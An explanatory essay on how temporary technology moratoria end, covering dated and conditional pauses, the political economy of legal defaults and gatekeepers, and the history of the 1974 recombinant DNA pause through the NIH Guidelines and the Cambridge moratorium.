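# What happens when temporary technology moratoria end

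## What a technology moratorium is and the ways it can end

A technology moratorium is a halt to developing or using a technology, presented as temporary by whoever declares it. Governments, groups of scientists and individual companies have all declared them, usually to gain time. Governments use that time to investigate, rewrite regulations or respond to a crisis, according to *Pausing Progress*, an Engineering Inc. article on stops to data centre construction. Earlier moratoria covered recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different sources), gain-of-function research (experiments that make a disease agent more harmful or better at spreading), police use of facial recognition, and self-driving vehicles. In 2026, AI companies introduced pauses of their own.

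A pause gives time to write rules but does not oblige anyone to write them, so the activity can start again with nothing new in place. Before relying on a pause for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), it makes sense to ask which features of past pauses were associated with lasting rules and which with a return to business as before. Lawmakers and journalists use several of the relevant terms loosely, so these need defining first.

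"Moratorium" and "pause" mean the same thing. A suspension is narrower, because it applies to one organisation, which stops by choice or on a regulator's orders while others may continue. The distinction matters commercially because a suspended company can lose ground to its rivals, while a general moratorium holds the rivals back too. Official usage often ignores this distinction. In the May 2025 executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the US president called for the "suspension" of federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research. That stop applied to federally funded laboratories in general, so it was a moratorium.

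A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. On any given day, a ban and a moratorium can impose the same duty, but they differ in what policymakers have promised about the future. *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, a study of how governments and critics use the term, found that measures called bans rarely prohibit a technology completely. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas draws a related distinction between delaying a technology and "restraint", a decision to withhold it indefinitely.

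### Dated and conditional pauses

A dated pause ends on a fixed day unless someone extends it. In 2019 California passed one, *CA AB1215*, which barred police from using biometric surveillance (software that identifies people by their faces or other bodily traits) with officers' cameras. The section was to remain in effect "only until January 1, 2023". An automatic end date gives a bargaining advantage to whoever prefers the default at expiry, meaning what is lawful after the pause ends if nobody has acted.

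A conditional pause ends when a stated event occurs, so its length is not fixed in advance, and the event that ends it may later be undone. Such pauses are common in land-use law. Around Lake Tahoe, a regional agency suspended most building on high-hazard land until it adopted a new plan, which took 32 months. On the day the agency adopted the plan, in April 1984, California sued to block it as too weak. A federal court then blocked the plan until the agency adopted a revised version in 1987, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief in the later *Tahoe-Sierra* case.

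A conditional pause can also be set to end when a rule is adopted. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until legislation is passed, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. A condition like that makes it hard for the activity to resume with no rule in place, but a deadlocked legislature could leave the pause running for years.

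Two of the best-known pauses in science, which people often describe as time-limited, had no end date. The first began with a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in which a committee of eleven scientists asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. The deferral was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods of preventing the molecules from spreading. Near the end of the letter, the committee stated the condition more loosely, as lasting until scientists had made "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution" of the open questions. It named nobody to judge when the field had met either condition. The closest it came to setting a date was requesting an international meeting early the following year.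 Scientists still observed the moratorium universally, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped releasing new federal money for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The confusion over this pause comes from the phrase "time-limited" in *Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (U.S. Government, 2014), which referred to the deliberation, not the pause. Officials estimated that the advisory steps would take six months and writing a policy three more, with the whole process done in under a year. The pause itself was to last until the government adopted a new policy, even if that took longer than estimated. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, read the terms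 the same way in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*.

The 2025 order on the same kind of research has a similar structure but a less definite end. The White House gave officials 120 days to produce a new policy and said the suspension would last "at least until" they completed it. The deadline applied only to writing the policy, so the suspension did not end automatically after 120 days. The words "at least" also allowed the government to add conditions, which it later did. In July 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, announced in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the government was issuing the policy. The suspension would continue until agencies had published guidance for carrying out the policy and set up the review bodies it called for.

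Some proposals specify only a minimum length. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. *Why They're Worried* (2023), an interview study of signatories, found that they shared a wish to slow down and consider the technology's context but disagreed about the risks and about which solutions were viable. People can evidently support a pause without agreeing on what would justify ending it, which makes it harder to write a condition for ending it later.

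### Six endings

Advocates of a pause usually hope it will end with a binding rule, meaning one with a penalty that those it covers cannot waive for themselves. Statutes, regulations and permit conditions qualify, as do funding conditions that the funder enforces. The activity then resumes under the rule.

A pause may instead produce a soft rule, a guideline or company policy that its author can change or ignore without penalty. Soft rules can still be strictly worded, and people may follow them faithfully for years.

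Quiet resumption means that the activity restarts with no new binding rule. It may restart under a soft rule or under no new rule at all, so this ending overlaps with the previous one. Older laws on safety, privacy or liability may still apply.

In an indefinite extension, a moratorium outlasts its stated purpose. This happens by default when the event that would end a conditional pause never occurs, and through repeated renewal when the pause has an end date. The clearest example of renewal comes from trade. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed to refrain temporarily from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they set up a work programme to examine the issues and make recommendations. IISD's *Online Tariffs*, written after a decision not to renew the moratorium again, reports that members had renewed it at every biennial ministerial conference while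 the work programme produced only modest concrete results. Renewing the moratorium was simpler than settling the question it was meant to settle. That pattern carries over easily enough to technology moratoria, although this one held back a tax.

A pause can also become a permanent prohibition, meaning one with no built-in end, though a later government can usually repeal it. The prohibition may be partial. For example, a funder can permanently stop paying for a type of work while privately funded work remains legal.

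Lastly, the party that paused may abandon the activity, with or without a formal rule against it. Maas collected many cases of states and firms giving up technologies they had pursued or planned. Most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended this way, as did nuclear-powered aircraft and an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. The reasons included fear of the risks, cost and bureaucratic infighting. Few of these programmes went through a declared pause, so they are evidence that abandonment happens, but not that pauses cause it. Competitors also remain free to pursue a technology that one party has abandoned.

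One pause can end in several of these ways at once, because different people followed it for different reasons. A university may resume work under a binding rule on the same day that a private company resumes without one.

### Four tests of how binding an outcome is

Outcomes called "binding" differ a good deal in who the rule covers, what the penalty is, who can grant exceptions, and how hard the rule is to undo.

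Coverage comes first because a severe rule for a tenth of the field may matter less than a mild one for all of it. For penalties, both the size of the potential loss and who can start proceedings matter. The California Legislature let any person sue for a court order to stop a police agency from breaking the camera rule, so enforcement did not depend on a prosecutor choosing to act. In 2025, the White House threatened violators with immediate loss of federal funding and up to five years of ineligibility for life-science grants.

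The power to grant exceptions shows who controls a rule. In 2014 the U.S. Government allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Laboratories could not exempt themselves. Undoing a rule can be as simple as a company editing its own web page, or it can require a legislature to pass a repeal.

These tests are hard to apply to a safety guideline if a laboratory that breaks it loses its grant but privately funded laboratories are unaffected. The *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (NIH, 2024) are a real example. Their details suggest that they are binding for at least some laboratories, despite the word "guidelines" in the title.

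If a university takes any NIH money for recombinant research, all such research there must comply, including projects that a private donor pays for. NIH repeats this requirement in its grant terms, under *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. A company that takes no such money and has no other tie to NIH-funded work is only "encouraged" to follow the same standards.

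If a project at a covered institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or terminate funding for that project and for other recombinant research there, or require its own prior approval for every recombinant project at the institution. One careless laboratory can therefore cause others to lose their grants, which gives the whole university a reason to enforce the rules.

Research institutions and NIH share control over exceptions. A biosafety committee at the institution reviews most experiments, which leaves some discretion with people close to the research. But the central requirement is the containment level (the set of physical precautions), and the committee needs NIH's approval to lower it for any project, as NIH (2026) notes in a comparison of its current and proposed policies. For the most sensitive class of experiments, the NIH director must approve the work after an opportunity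 for public comment.

The Guidelines do worst on the fourth test. The director can change them without a vote in Congress, after giving the public and other agencies a chance to comment. NIH lists 28 amendments that took effect between July 1994 and September 2024. In August 2026 the agency released a draft policy that will replace the Guidelines once it is final, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Under the draft, NIH would extend its oversight to naturally occurring human pathogens, stop overseeing genetically modified plants, and let a single committee member approve some classes of work. Compliance would remain a condition of the grant.

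A university can avoid the rule by turning down the grants, but it cannot waive the rule and keep them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* explains that the Supreme Court treats federal funding conditions much like a contract, whose legitimacy rests on the recipient's knowing and voluntary acceptance. The guideline is therefore best seen as a binding rule for institutions with NIH money for such research and a soft rule for everyone else. Its total effect depends on how much of the field needs NIH funding.

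### How legal instruments differ in force

Most of the variation on the fourth test, and some on the first, comes from the type of instrument.

- A statute binds everyone within its terms, and it lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.
- A regulation binds to the same extent as a statute if it is valid, but the agency that wrote it can also repeal it, normally after public notice and comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).
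- A permit allows a named holder to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as importing animal pathogens into the United States, so an agency can stop one holder by withdrawing the permit and leave the others alone.
- An executive order has the force of law only where the president draws on a power from the Constitution or from Congress, and a later president can generally revoke it, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*.
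- A funding condition binds only those who take the money, and it must give them clear notice of what they have to do and what happens if they fail, as the Congressional Research Service puts it in *Federal Funding Conditions*.

US agencies can also write and change funding conditions quickly because, according to the Congressional Research Service, they need not follow the notice-and-comment procedure for matters relating to grants. A moratorium can combine instruments. The 2025 order, for example, reaches laboratories largely through the terms that agencies put into their grants and contracts.

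### The end written into each pause

The table sets out how the authors of four pauses, and of one widely publicised call for a pause, provided for its end.

| Subject | Who paused | When | End written into the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Committee of scientists, inviting colleagues worldwide to join | July 1974 | Conditional: better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate methods to prevent spread |
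| Gain-of-function research | US government, for new federal funding | October 2014 | Conditional: adoption of a new policy, estimated at under a year |
| Facial recognition with police cameras | California Legislature | 2019 | Dated: January 1, 2023 |
| Training of the most powerful AI systems | Nobody; the Future of Life Institute's letter asked developers to pause | March 2023 | Minimum length only: at least six months |
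| Gain-of-function research | White House, for federally funded work | May 2025 | Conditional: "at least until" completion of a new policy, due in 120 days |

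## What is lawful the day after: why the default matters

If nobody writes new rules, a pause with a fixed end date usually gives way to whatever was lawful before it, while a pause that lasts until a condition is met keeps the activity prohibited. Either default applies without a vote, so people who favor it have a reason to prevent one.

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) treats the default as the only formal difference between temporary and permanent statutes. A permanent statute continues until the legislature repeals it, while a temporary one stops unless the legislature renews it. The default matters because passing laws is hard. Gersen, a legal scholar, thinks it is almost certainly easier to block a repeal than to pass something new, so whichever side has to pass something starts at a disadvantage. Opponents of a three-year law also have little reason to fight for its repeal in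 the second year, because they can save their effort and block its renewal in the third. Opponents of a moratorium with an end date should likewise have little reason to seek early repeal.

When the First Congress debated whether its law on import duties should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal.

### Setters and gatekeepers

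The standard model of how defaults affect legislation comes from local school budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) imagined an official, called the setter, who proposes a spending level that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter, who proposes the budget, wants as much spending as possible. They proved that when the fallback budget is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further can raise the budget voters approve and never reduces it. If rejecting the proposal would close the schools, most people will accept a larger budget than they would like.

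They also suggested a test. In Oregon, the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on its spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year, so similar districts could have very different fallbacks. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal studied the effects of a later change to this rule in *The twilight of the setter*. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, which sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. This is good evidence that a default can change what people vote for, although school taxes are very different from technology.

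A gatekeeper, such as a legislative committee, has a cruder power than a setter because it decides whether a bill reaches the floor but does not control what the full chamber then does with it. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this power in 1983. In the simplest case, the gatekeeper only has to compare the default, which stands if it holds the bill back, with the majority's preferred version of the bill, which passes if it lets the bill through.

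### A worked example

Suppose the rules for a technology can run from 0 (no rule) to 10 (total ban). Most legislators are content with 4, so any bill that reaches the floor passes at 4. One gatekeeper prefers 1 (light regulation) and the other prefers 9 (nearly a ban), and each wants a result as close to that as possible. The table shows what each would do if they alone could block the bill.

| Gatekeeper prefers | Default | Distance to default | Distance to bill at 4 | Decision | Resulting rule |
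|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Blocks | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 3 | Lets through | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Lets through | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 5 | Lets through | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 5 | Blocks | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 | Blocks | 6 |

On a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a ban), a gatekeeper who prefers 1 blocks a bill when inaction means no rule, but accepts the same bill when inaction means a ban. A gatekeeper who prefers 9 does the reverse. If a pause expires on a set date and the default returns to 0, passing a rule therefore depends on the goodwill of people who want little regulation. An open-ended prohibition, such as California's bar on heavy driverless trucks, sets the default near 10 and gives those people a reason to want a rule.

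A moderate gatekeeper who prefers 3 would let the bill through even with a default of 0, because the bill at 4 is closer to their preference (a distance of 1) than no rule at all (a distance of 3). On this scale, when the default is no rule, a gatekeeper would block the bill only if they prefer something below 2.

If both of the original gatekeepers can block, one of them always will, unless the default is already 4, the policy the majority wants. The default therefore stays in force. A default of 0 is 4 points from what the majority wants, and a default of 10 is 6 points away. An interim rule at 6, which applies until the legislature agrees on something else, is 2 points away.

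The case with several gatekeepers is probably closer to how the US Congress works than the case with one. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh 2015) lists several people whose consent a federal law may need, including the president, the median member of the House majority and the 60th senator, whose vote can end a filibuster. Oh argues that the renewal of a temporary law depends on whether these people can accept the permanent law that would return if it lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself.

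An interim rule is not always the best choice. If only the gatekeeper who prefers 9 could block, a default of 0 would produce 4, while the interim rule would leave the result at 6. And an interim rule at 9 would leave a deadlocked legislature further from 4 than no rule would. So a moderate interim rule works as insurance for people who do not know who will control the agenda when the pause ends. Also, 4 is only what the majority wants, and the majority could be wrong about the danger.

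A moderate default also limits what the bill's writer can get. Suppose the writer prefers 9, the majority prefers 4, and the majority can only accept or reject the bill. If the default is 0, meaning no rule, the majority will accept anything up to 8, which is as far from 4 as 0 is, so the writer can get 8. If an interim rule sets the default at 6, the writer can get no more than 6. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about a 1976 bill to make Congress review federal programmes from zero every five years. They warned that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline, and that a fallback above zero might control important spending better.

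Lawmakers can write an interim rule before they need it. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, Ranchordás recommends "sunrise clauses" for some new technologies. These provisions take effect only after a set date and once certain conditions hold. Such a clause could put basic safety requirements into force on the day a pause ends. Ranchordás favours them for a different reason, which is that they give developers time to adjust and keep regulators from acting too early.

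An interim rule can itself be hard to agree on. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, modelled negotiations in which each agreement becomes the default for the next round. They found that this makes conflict worse, and that people with very similar preferences can behave as if they had little in common. If both sides expect an interim rule to last, they have reason to fight over it as though it were permanent.

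### Where the model can fail

The example assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. Romer and Rosenthal made the same assumption in 1978, for a single vote with full turnout, and left out vote trading between legislators across issues. Their follow-up paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), dealt with uncertain turnout and repeated elections. Pauses raise a further problem, because people often declare them to learn something, and what they learn may change their minds. If an accident during the pause moved the majority from 4 to 7, and the default were 6, the strict gatekeeper would stop blocking and the permissive one would start, which the default's designer would not have planned for.

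It also assumes that the gatekeeper can block change. In the US House of Representatives, members can use a discharge petition to bring a bill to the floor without the committee's agreement. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) attributes a committee's influence to the rules on who proposes, amends and vetoes, especially at the late stage when the two chambers reconcile their versions of a bill. A committee that looks powerful early on may therefore owe that power to what it can do at this later stage. Outside legislatures, it can be harder to identify who can block change. If a national agency refuses to write a rule, a city or a court may act instead.

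The assumption I would expect to fail most often is that everyone believes the default will take effect.

Habitual renewal weakens that belief. In the example, the gatekeeper who prefers 9 faces a dated pause with an official default of 0. If legislators might extend the pause, keeping the rule at 10, the gatekeeper has to weigh both possibilities. At an even chance of extension, the expected distance is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5, the same as the distance to the bill. Once extension looks more likely than not, the gatekeeper blocks the permanent rule and waits for another renewal, because the end date in the statute no longer puts pressure on them.

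Doubt that the ban will hold can also undermine a default of 10. If the ban's failure would leave no rule at all, the gatekeeper who prefers 1 will accept the bill only while they think the ban has more than a one-in-four chance of holding. They may well think the chance is lower if officials keep granting exceptions or companies are ignoring the ban.

Legislatures can also extend a measure retroactively. In January 2013, the US Congress revived tax breaks that had lapsed at the end of 2011 and backdated them, so taxpayers who had treated the lapse as final were wrong. Backdating works less well for a pause on a technology, because Congress can refund last year's tax but cannot undo an experiment run, or retrieve a product sold, while the activity was lawful. A gap in a pause therefore matters more than a gap in a tax break, which makes the threat of a lapse more credible.

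Even after a real lapse, behaviour may not return to what it was. *After the sunset*, an article on the residual effects of temporary laws, presents evidence that such laws can affect compliance after they expire, including compliance that never depended on enforcement. A company that built a safety review to satisfy a temporary rule might keep it. If so, more caution would remain than the legal default suggests, although nobody could enforce it.

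### How often temporary laws last

The evidence on this is thin, and nearly all of it comes from outside technology. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) noted that there were few empirical studies of how legislatures use temporary laws. His own research on the Knesset, Israel's parliament, found that most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common assumption that such laws rarely end. Many of them may still have been extended, even several times, before they expired.

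The use of temporary laws in Israel has also grown. *שעתן היפה של הוראות השעה* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019), a Hebrew-language study, covers all the laws that the Knesset passed between February 1949 and June 2018. Its counts add up to 607 temporary laws. Temporary laws made up 3.87% of all laws in the first decade and 12.77% in the last. The study identified them by their titles, so it missed some laws whose end date appeared only in the text. Its example is a temporary 1999 act against human cloning and genetic changes to reproductive cells.

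Gersen describes a range of outcomes for temporary laws in the United States but gives no overall renewal rate. Congress let its ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. It renewed the law on independent counsels several times before letting it lapse, and it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act in 2006, after a three-month extension. It also extended a 1998 moratorium on state taxes on internet access. Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 three years into its five-year term. Gersen chose these cases to show how varied temporary laws are, so they can't be used to estimate how likely renewal is.

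Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, describes how a temporary measure can become entrenched. Lawmakers adopted a subsidy as a local fix for a temporary problem, and it grew in scope and size until it was extremely difficult to repeal. This is a single case, and subsidies create recipients who lobby to keep them. Companies that profit from a rival technology may also lobby to keep a pause, but the businesses it stops will lobby to end it.

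Experiments offer some evidence that people renew a measure partly because it is already in force. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (2020), Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy that would let interrogators use physical force on terrorism suspects. When the researchers presented the policy as new, 59.2% approved it. When they presented it as already in force, 74.8% were willing to continue it, even though the researchers gave no information on whether it had worked. Whether the policy had existed for six months or five years made no significant difference.

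These respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and the policy expanded the state's powers, whereas a technology pause would restrict companies or researchers, so I would not expect the gap of about 16 points to carry over to a legislature deciding whether to extend a pause. The result still suggests that a measure can gain support just by being in force, which would favour extending a pause as much as keeping an interim rule.

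Supporters of end dates hope to make lawmakers look at the evidence again. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding partly on this ground. Motsenok and colleagues cite case studies of counterterrorism laws in which legislatures often extended the measures without further deliberation. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, also doubts that end dates give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and argues that legislatures should prefer permanent laws. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is compelling for tax but that she applies it too broadly. Technology is arguably a better case for temporary rules, since early judgements about a new risk are more likely to be wrong. Gersen sees the most value in temporary rules in that situation.

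Almost all of this research concerns laws that end on a date. Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, notes that clauses tied to a condition are more complex and that scholars have debated them less. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and both federal pauses on gain-of-function research were conditional, so the evidence on them has to come mainly from their case histories.

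## Recombinant DNA: a scientists' pause, national guidelines and a city ordinance

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research ended in national guidelines that bound scientists with federal grants and a local law that covered everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Congress considered a dozen bills to cover the rest of the country but passed none.

The pause grew out of a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to put genes from an animal tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, recounts that microbiologists urged Berg to call the work off, which he did in early 1972. In June 1973, scientists at a research conference heard that it was becoming easy to join DNA from different species and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Only a slim majority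 wanted to publish the request. The Academy turned to Berg, who met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974.

David Baltimore and Richard Roblin were ready to call for a halt to a wide range of experiments, while others in the group felt that even suggesting a moratorium infringed scientists' right to choose their own research. All eight thought two classes of experiment too dangerous to continue without guidelines. They disagreed about a third, much broader class, in which the risks varied widely, and in the published letter they asked scientists to defer only the first two.

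The group also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. NIH did so that October, within three months of the letter, creating the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

The voluntary pause had some informal support. One company that sold enzymes for this work enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned everything on the letter's list.

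### Asilomar and the sliding scale

In February 1975, 83 American molecular biologists, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Nearly all the scientists accepted that the research carried some hazard, but they could not agree on what it was. Some resisted calling any experiment hazardous because they feared this would turn the moratorium into a permanent ban. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists appeared careless.

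Berg later recalled that the debate changed course when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and requiring stricter precautions for the riskier ones. The participants settled on four levels of precaution. The lowest required little more than ordinary hygiene, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. The highest required airlocks, filtered exhaust air and showers for staff on the way out. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, also proposed working only with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory, as a second barrier if the first failed.

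This sliding scale solved a problem with the letter's terms. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards, but evaluating them properly would take experiments, and nobody could say how much evaluation was enough. With the scale, the participants only had to agree on a rough ranking of experiments and the precautions for each rank, not on whether the research was safe. A laboratory could then check for itself whether it had the equipment. If participants had doubts about an experiment, they could move it up a level instead of keeping everyone waiting. The most cautious scientists also got part of what they wanted, because the conference recommended that nobody yet perform certain experiments, even in the best facilities available.

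Roger Dworkin, a law professor, gave the scientists another reason to agree when he explained in a talk that they could be liable for harm their experiments caused and that the Department of Labor could already regulate laboratories as workplaces. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, still disagreed and wrote a minority report calling for more data before any recombinant work went ahead. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the recommendations that June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

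Whether the pause ended at the conference depends on how its end is defined. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in July 1975, wrote in the preface to his memoir that the conference voted to replace the moratorium with rules on containment, which would make the pause seven months long. Peterson dates the return to experiments to mid-1976, when NIH issued its Guidelines, which would make it nearly two years. Between the conference and the Guidelines, scientists worked from recommendations that no funder had yet made a condition of its grants.

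In mid-1975 the NIH committee drafting the guidelines produced a version that many biologists thought weaker than what Asilomar had recommended. Berg objected, and 48 scientists signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the text in December. Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, which many researchers resented. It took place in February 1976. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson wrote that by that spring the Asilomar agreements were losing influence over scientists and critics in several towns were threatening local bans. He issued the Guidelines on June 23, 1976, without waiting for the environmental impact statement that government lawyers had warned him he might need. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued in May 1977.

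### Who had to obey

Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations because scientists disliked formal rules and NIH could revise guidelines faster as evidence came in, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He also had little choice, since NIH had no statutory power to regulate. Its authority extended only to its own staff and to recipients of its grants and contracts.

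The first version therefore bound only research that NIH supported, as Johnson (1982) explained to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. In September 1976 President Ford asked federal agencies to coordinate, and the other agencies that funded recombinant research soon agreed to impose the same conditions on their grant holders. The conditions then covered most of the field, because federal money paid for most recombinant research in the 1970s and few companies had started any.

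NIH did use the penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without approval. After an investigation, Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of winning new ones for three years. The record on laboratory work is less impressive. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the commercial race to clone the insulin gene. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, regards that race as poor evidence of effective regulation.

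Accounts differ on whether private companies had to follow the Guidelines. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow them. Peterson describes one way they might have done so. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve recombinant products only if their makers had followed the Guidelines. But in December 1978 the agency published only an intention to propose regulations, and four years later Johnson still described industry compliance as voluntary. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly chose to send their plans to the NIH committee. A company that hoped to sell a drug had good reason to comply, but it faced no penalty for research that broke the Guidelines.

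### Why the bills in Congress failed

Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus in early 1977 that Congress would legislate, with only the scope and strictness left to settle. A committee of federal agencies had studied the existing statutes and concluded that extending the Guidelines to all research would require a new one. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills. The most severe would have halted all the research until a risk assessment was complete, and others would have licensed laboratories and researchers. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill and a later House bill got through full committee, but neither reached the floor.

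New evidence about the risk is part of the explanation. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had helped shape the Guidelines, circulated a letter arguing for looser ones. In June, a meeting of specialists in infectious disease and bacteria at Falmouth, Massachusetts, strengthened the case that the weakened laboratory strain could not become an epidemic pathogen. The journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that legislation was advancing just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm were becoming less afraid.

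Those scientists also lobbied against Kennedy's bill. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion piece from 1977, 137 delegates at that summer's Gordon Conference, the meeting series where the affair had begun, signed a letter to Congress opposing it. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill in late September. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited the researchers' campaign for this, but called their assurances unreliable and reported that junior faculty at Harvard felt unable to object to senior colleagues' work. The effects of the new evidence and the lobbying are hard to separate, because the lobbyists relied mainly on that evidence.

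Many universities, however, wanted a federal law, provided it stopped cities and states from setting stricter rules. In April 1977 a Stanford geneticist complained to Kennedy that his amended bill had lost most of this protection, so every locality would have to argue over safe standards again (Stanford University Medical Center, 1977). Harvard lobbied hard on the point. When an amendment to a House bill weakened its override of local rules, the university withdrew its support, and the committee's chairman, Harley Staggers, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The committee eventually approved a different bill with a strong override, though some members thought Staggers had rushed the vote on that clause. The Senate version had no such clause, and environmental groups opposed any override.

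Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee on health, put more weight on procedure. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo from early 1978, he argued that the White House, NIH, the relevant subcommittees and most scientists had agreed on the substance all along, since they all wanted the NIH Guidelines to apply to everyone. He thought the 1977 bills stalled because they went into so much administrative detail that they attracted many amendments. Zimmerman was promoting a simpler bill and had reason to play down the disagreement, but his account is consistent with the absence of any proposal in Congress for rival safety standards.

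His interim bill would have applied the Guidelines' containment rules to all public and private research for two years while a commission studied what should follow. It provided for inspections, a $5,000 civil fine and court orders against violators. Fredrickson personally called it the most promising solution anyone had yet proposed. The bill would have let a city keep a stricter rule only if the rule was necessary to protect health or the environment, and Zimmerman correctly predicted a fight over that clause.

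None of these explanations is enough alone. If the safety evidence had settled the matter in 1977, NIH's director would hardly have endorsed a bill in 1978, and Harvard would not have spent that spring lobbying over the details of one. The override dispute explains why the two chambers differed that year. It does less to explain why Congress also took no action in 1980, when Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed only that people outside the Guidelines notify the government of their work. By then, fear of the research had probably faded too much for any bill to pass.

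If Congress did nothing, grant holders would stay under the Guidelines, most companies would go on following them, and research would continue. A legislator who disliked one clause could therefore let a bill die without being blamed for leaving the field unregulated. Delay also helped opponents of legislation, because each year without an accident weakened the case for a law. Administration officials also considered using a public health law that allowed regulations against communicable disease. Zimmerman thought this would have worked legally, but many officials feared the precedent it would set for regulating other activities.

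### Cambridge: from a three-month pause to an ordinance

In 1976 residents of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, became alarmed about the construction of a laboratory for recombinant research, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. After the second hearing, that summer, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of physical containment under the new Guidelines. *Current Opinion*, by Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists that welcomed the vote, reports that the council called it a "good faith" moratorium. The phrase suggests that councillors were relying on the universities' cooperation rather than a penalty.

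The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards and recommend what to do. By Peterson's count, its nine members were seven citizens from different parts of the city, a doctor and the city's health commissioner. None did scientific research. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a scholar of urban development, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site. The board met twice a week for four months and worked much like a jury, hearing each side in turn. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

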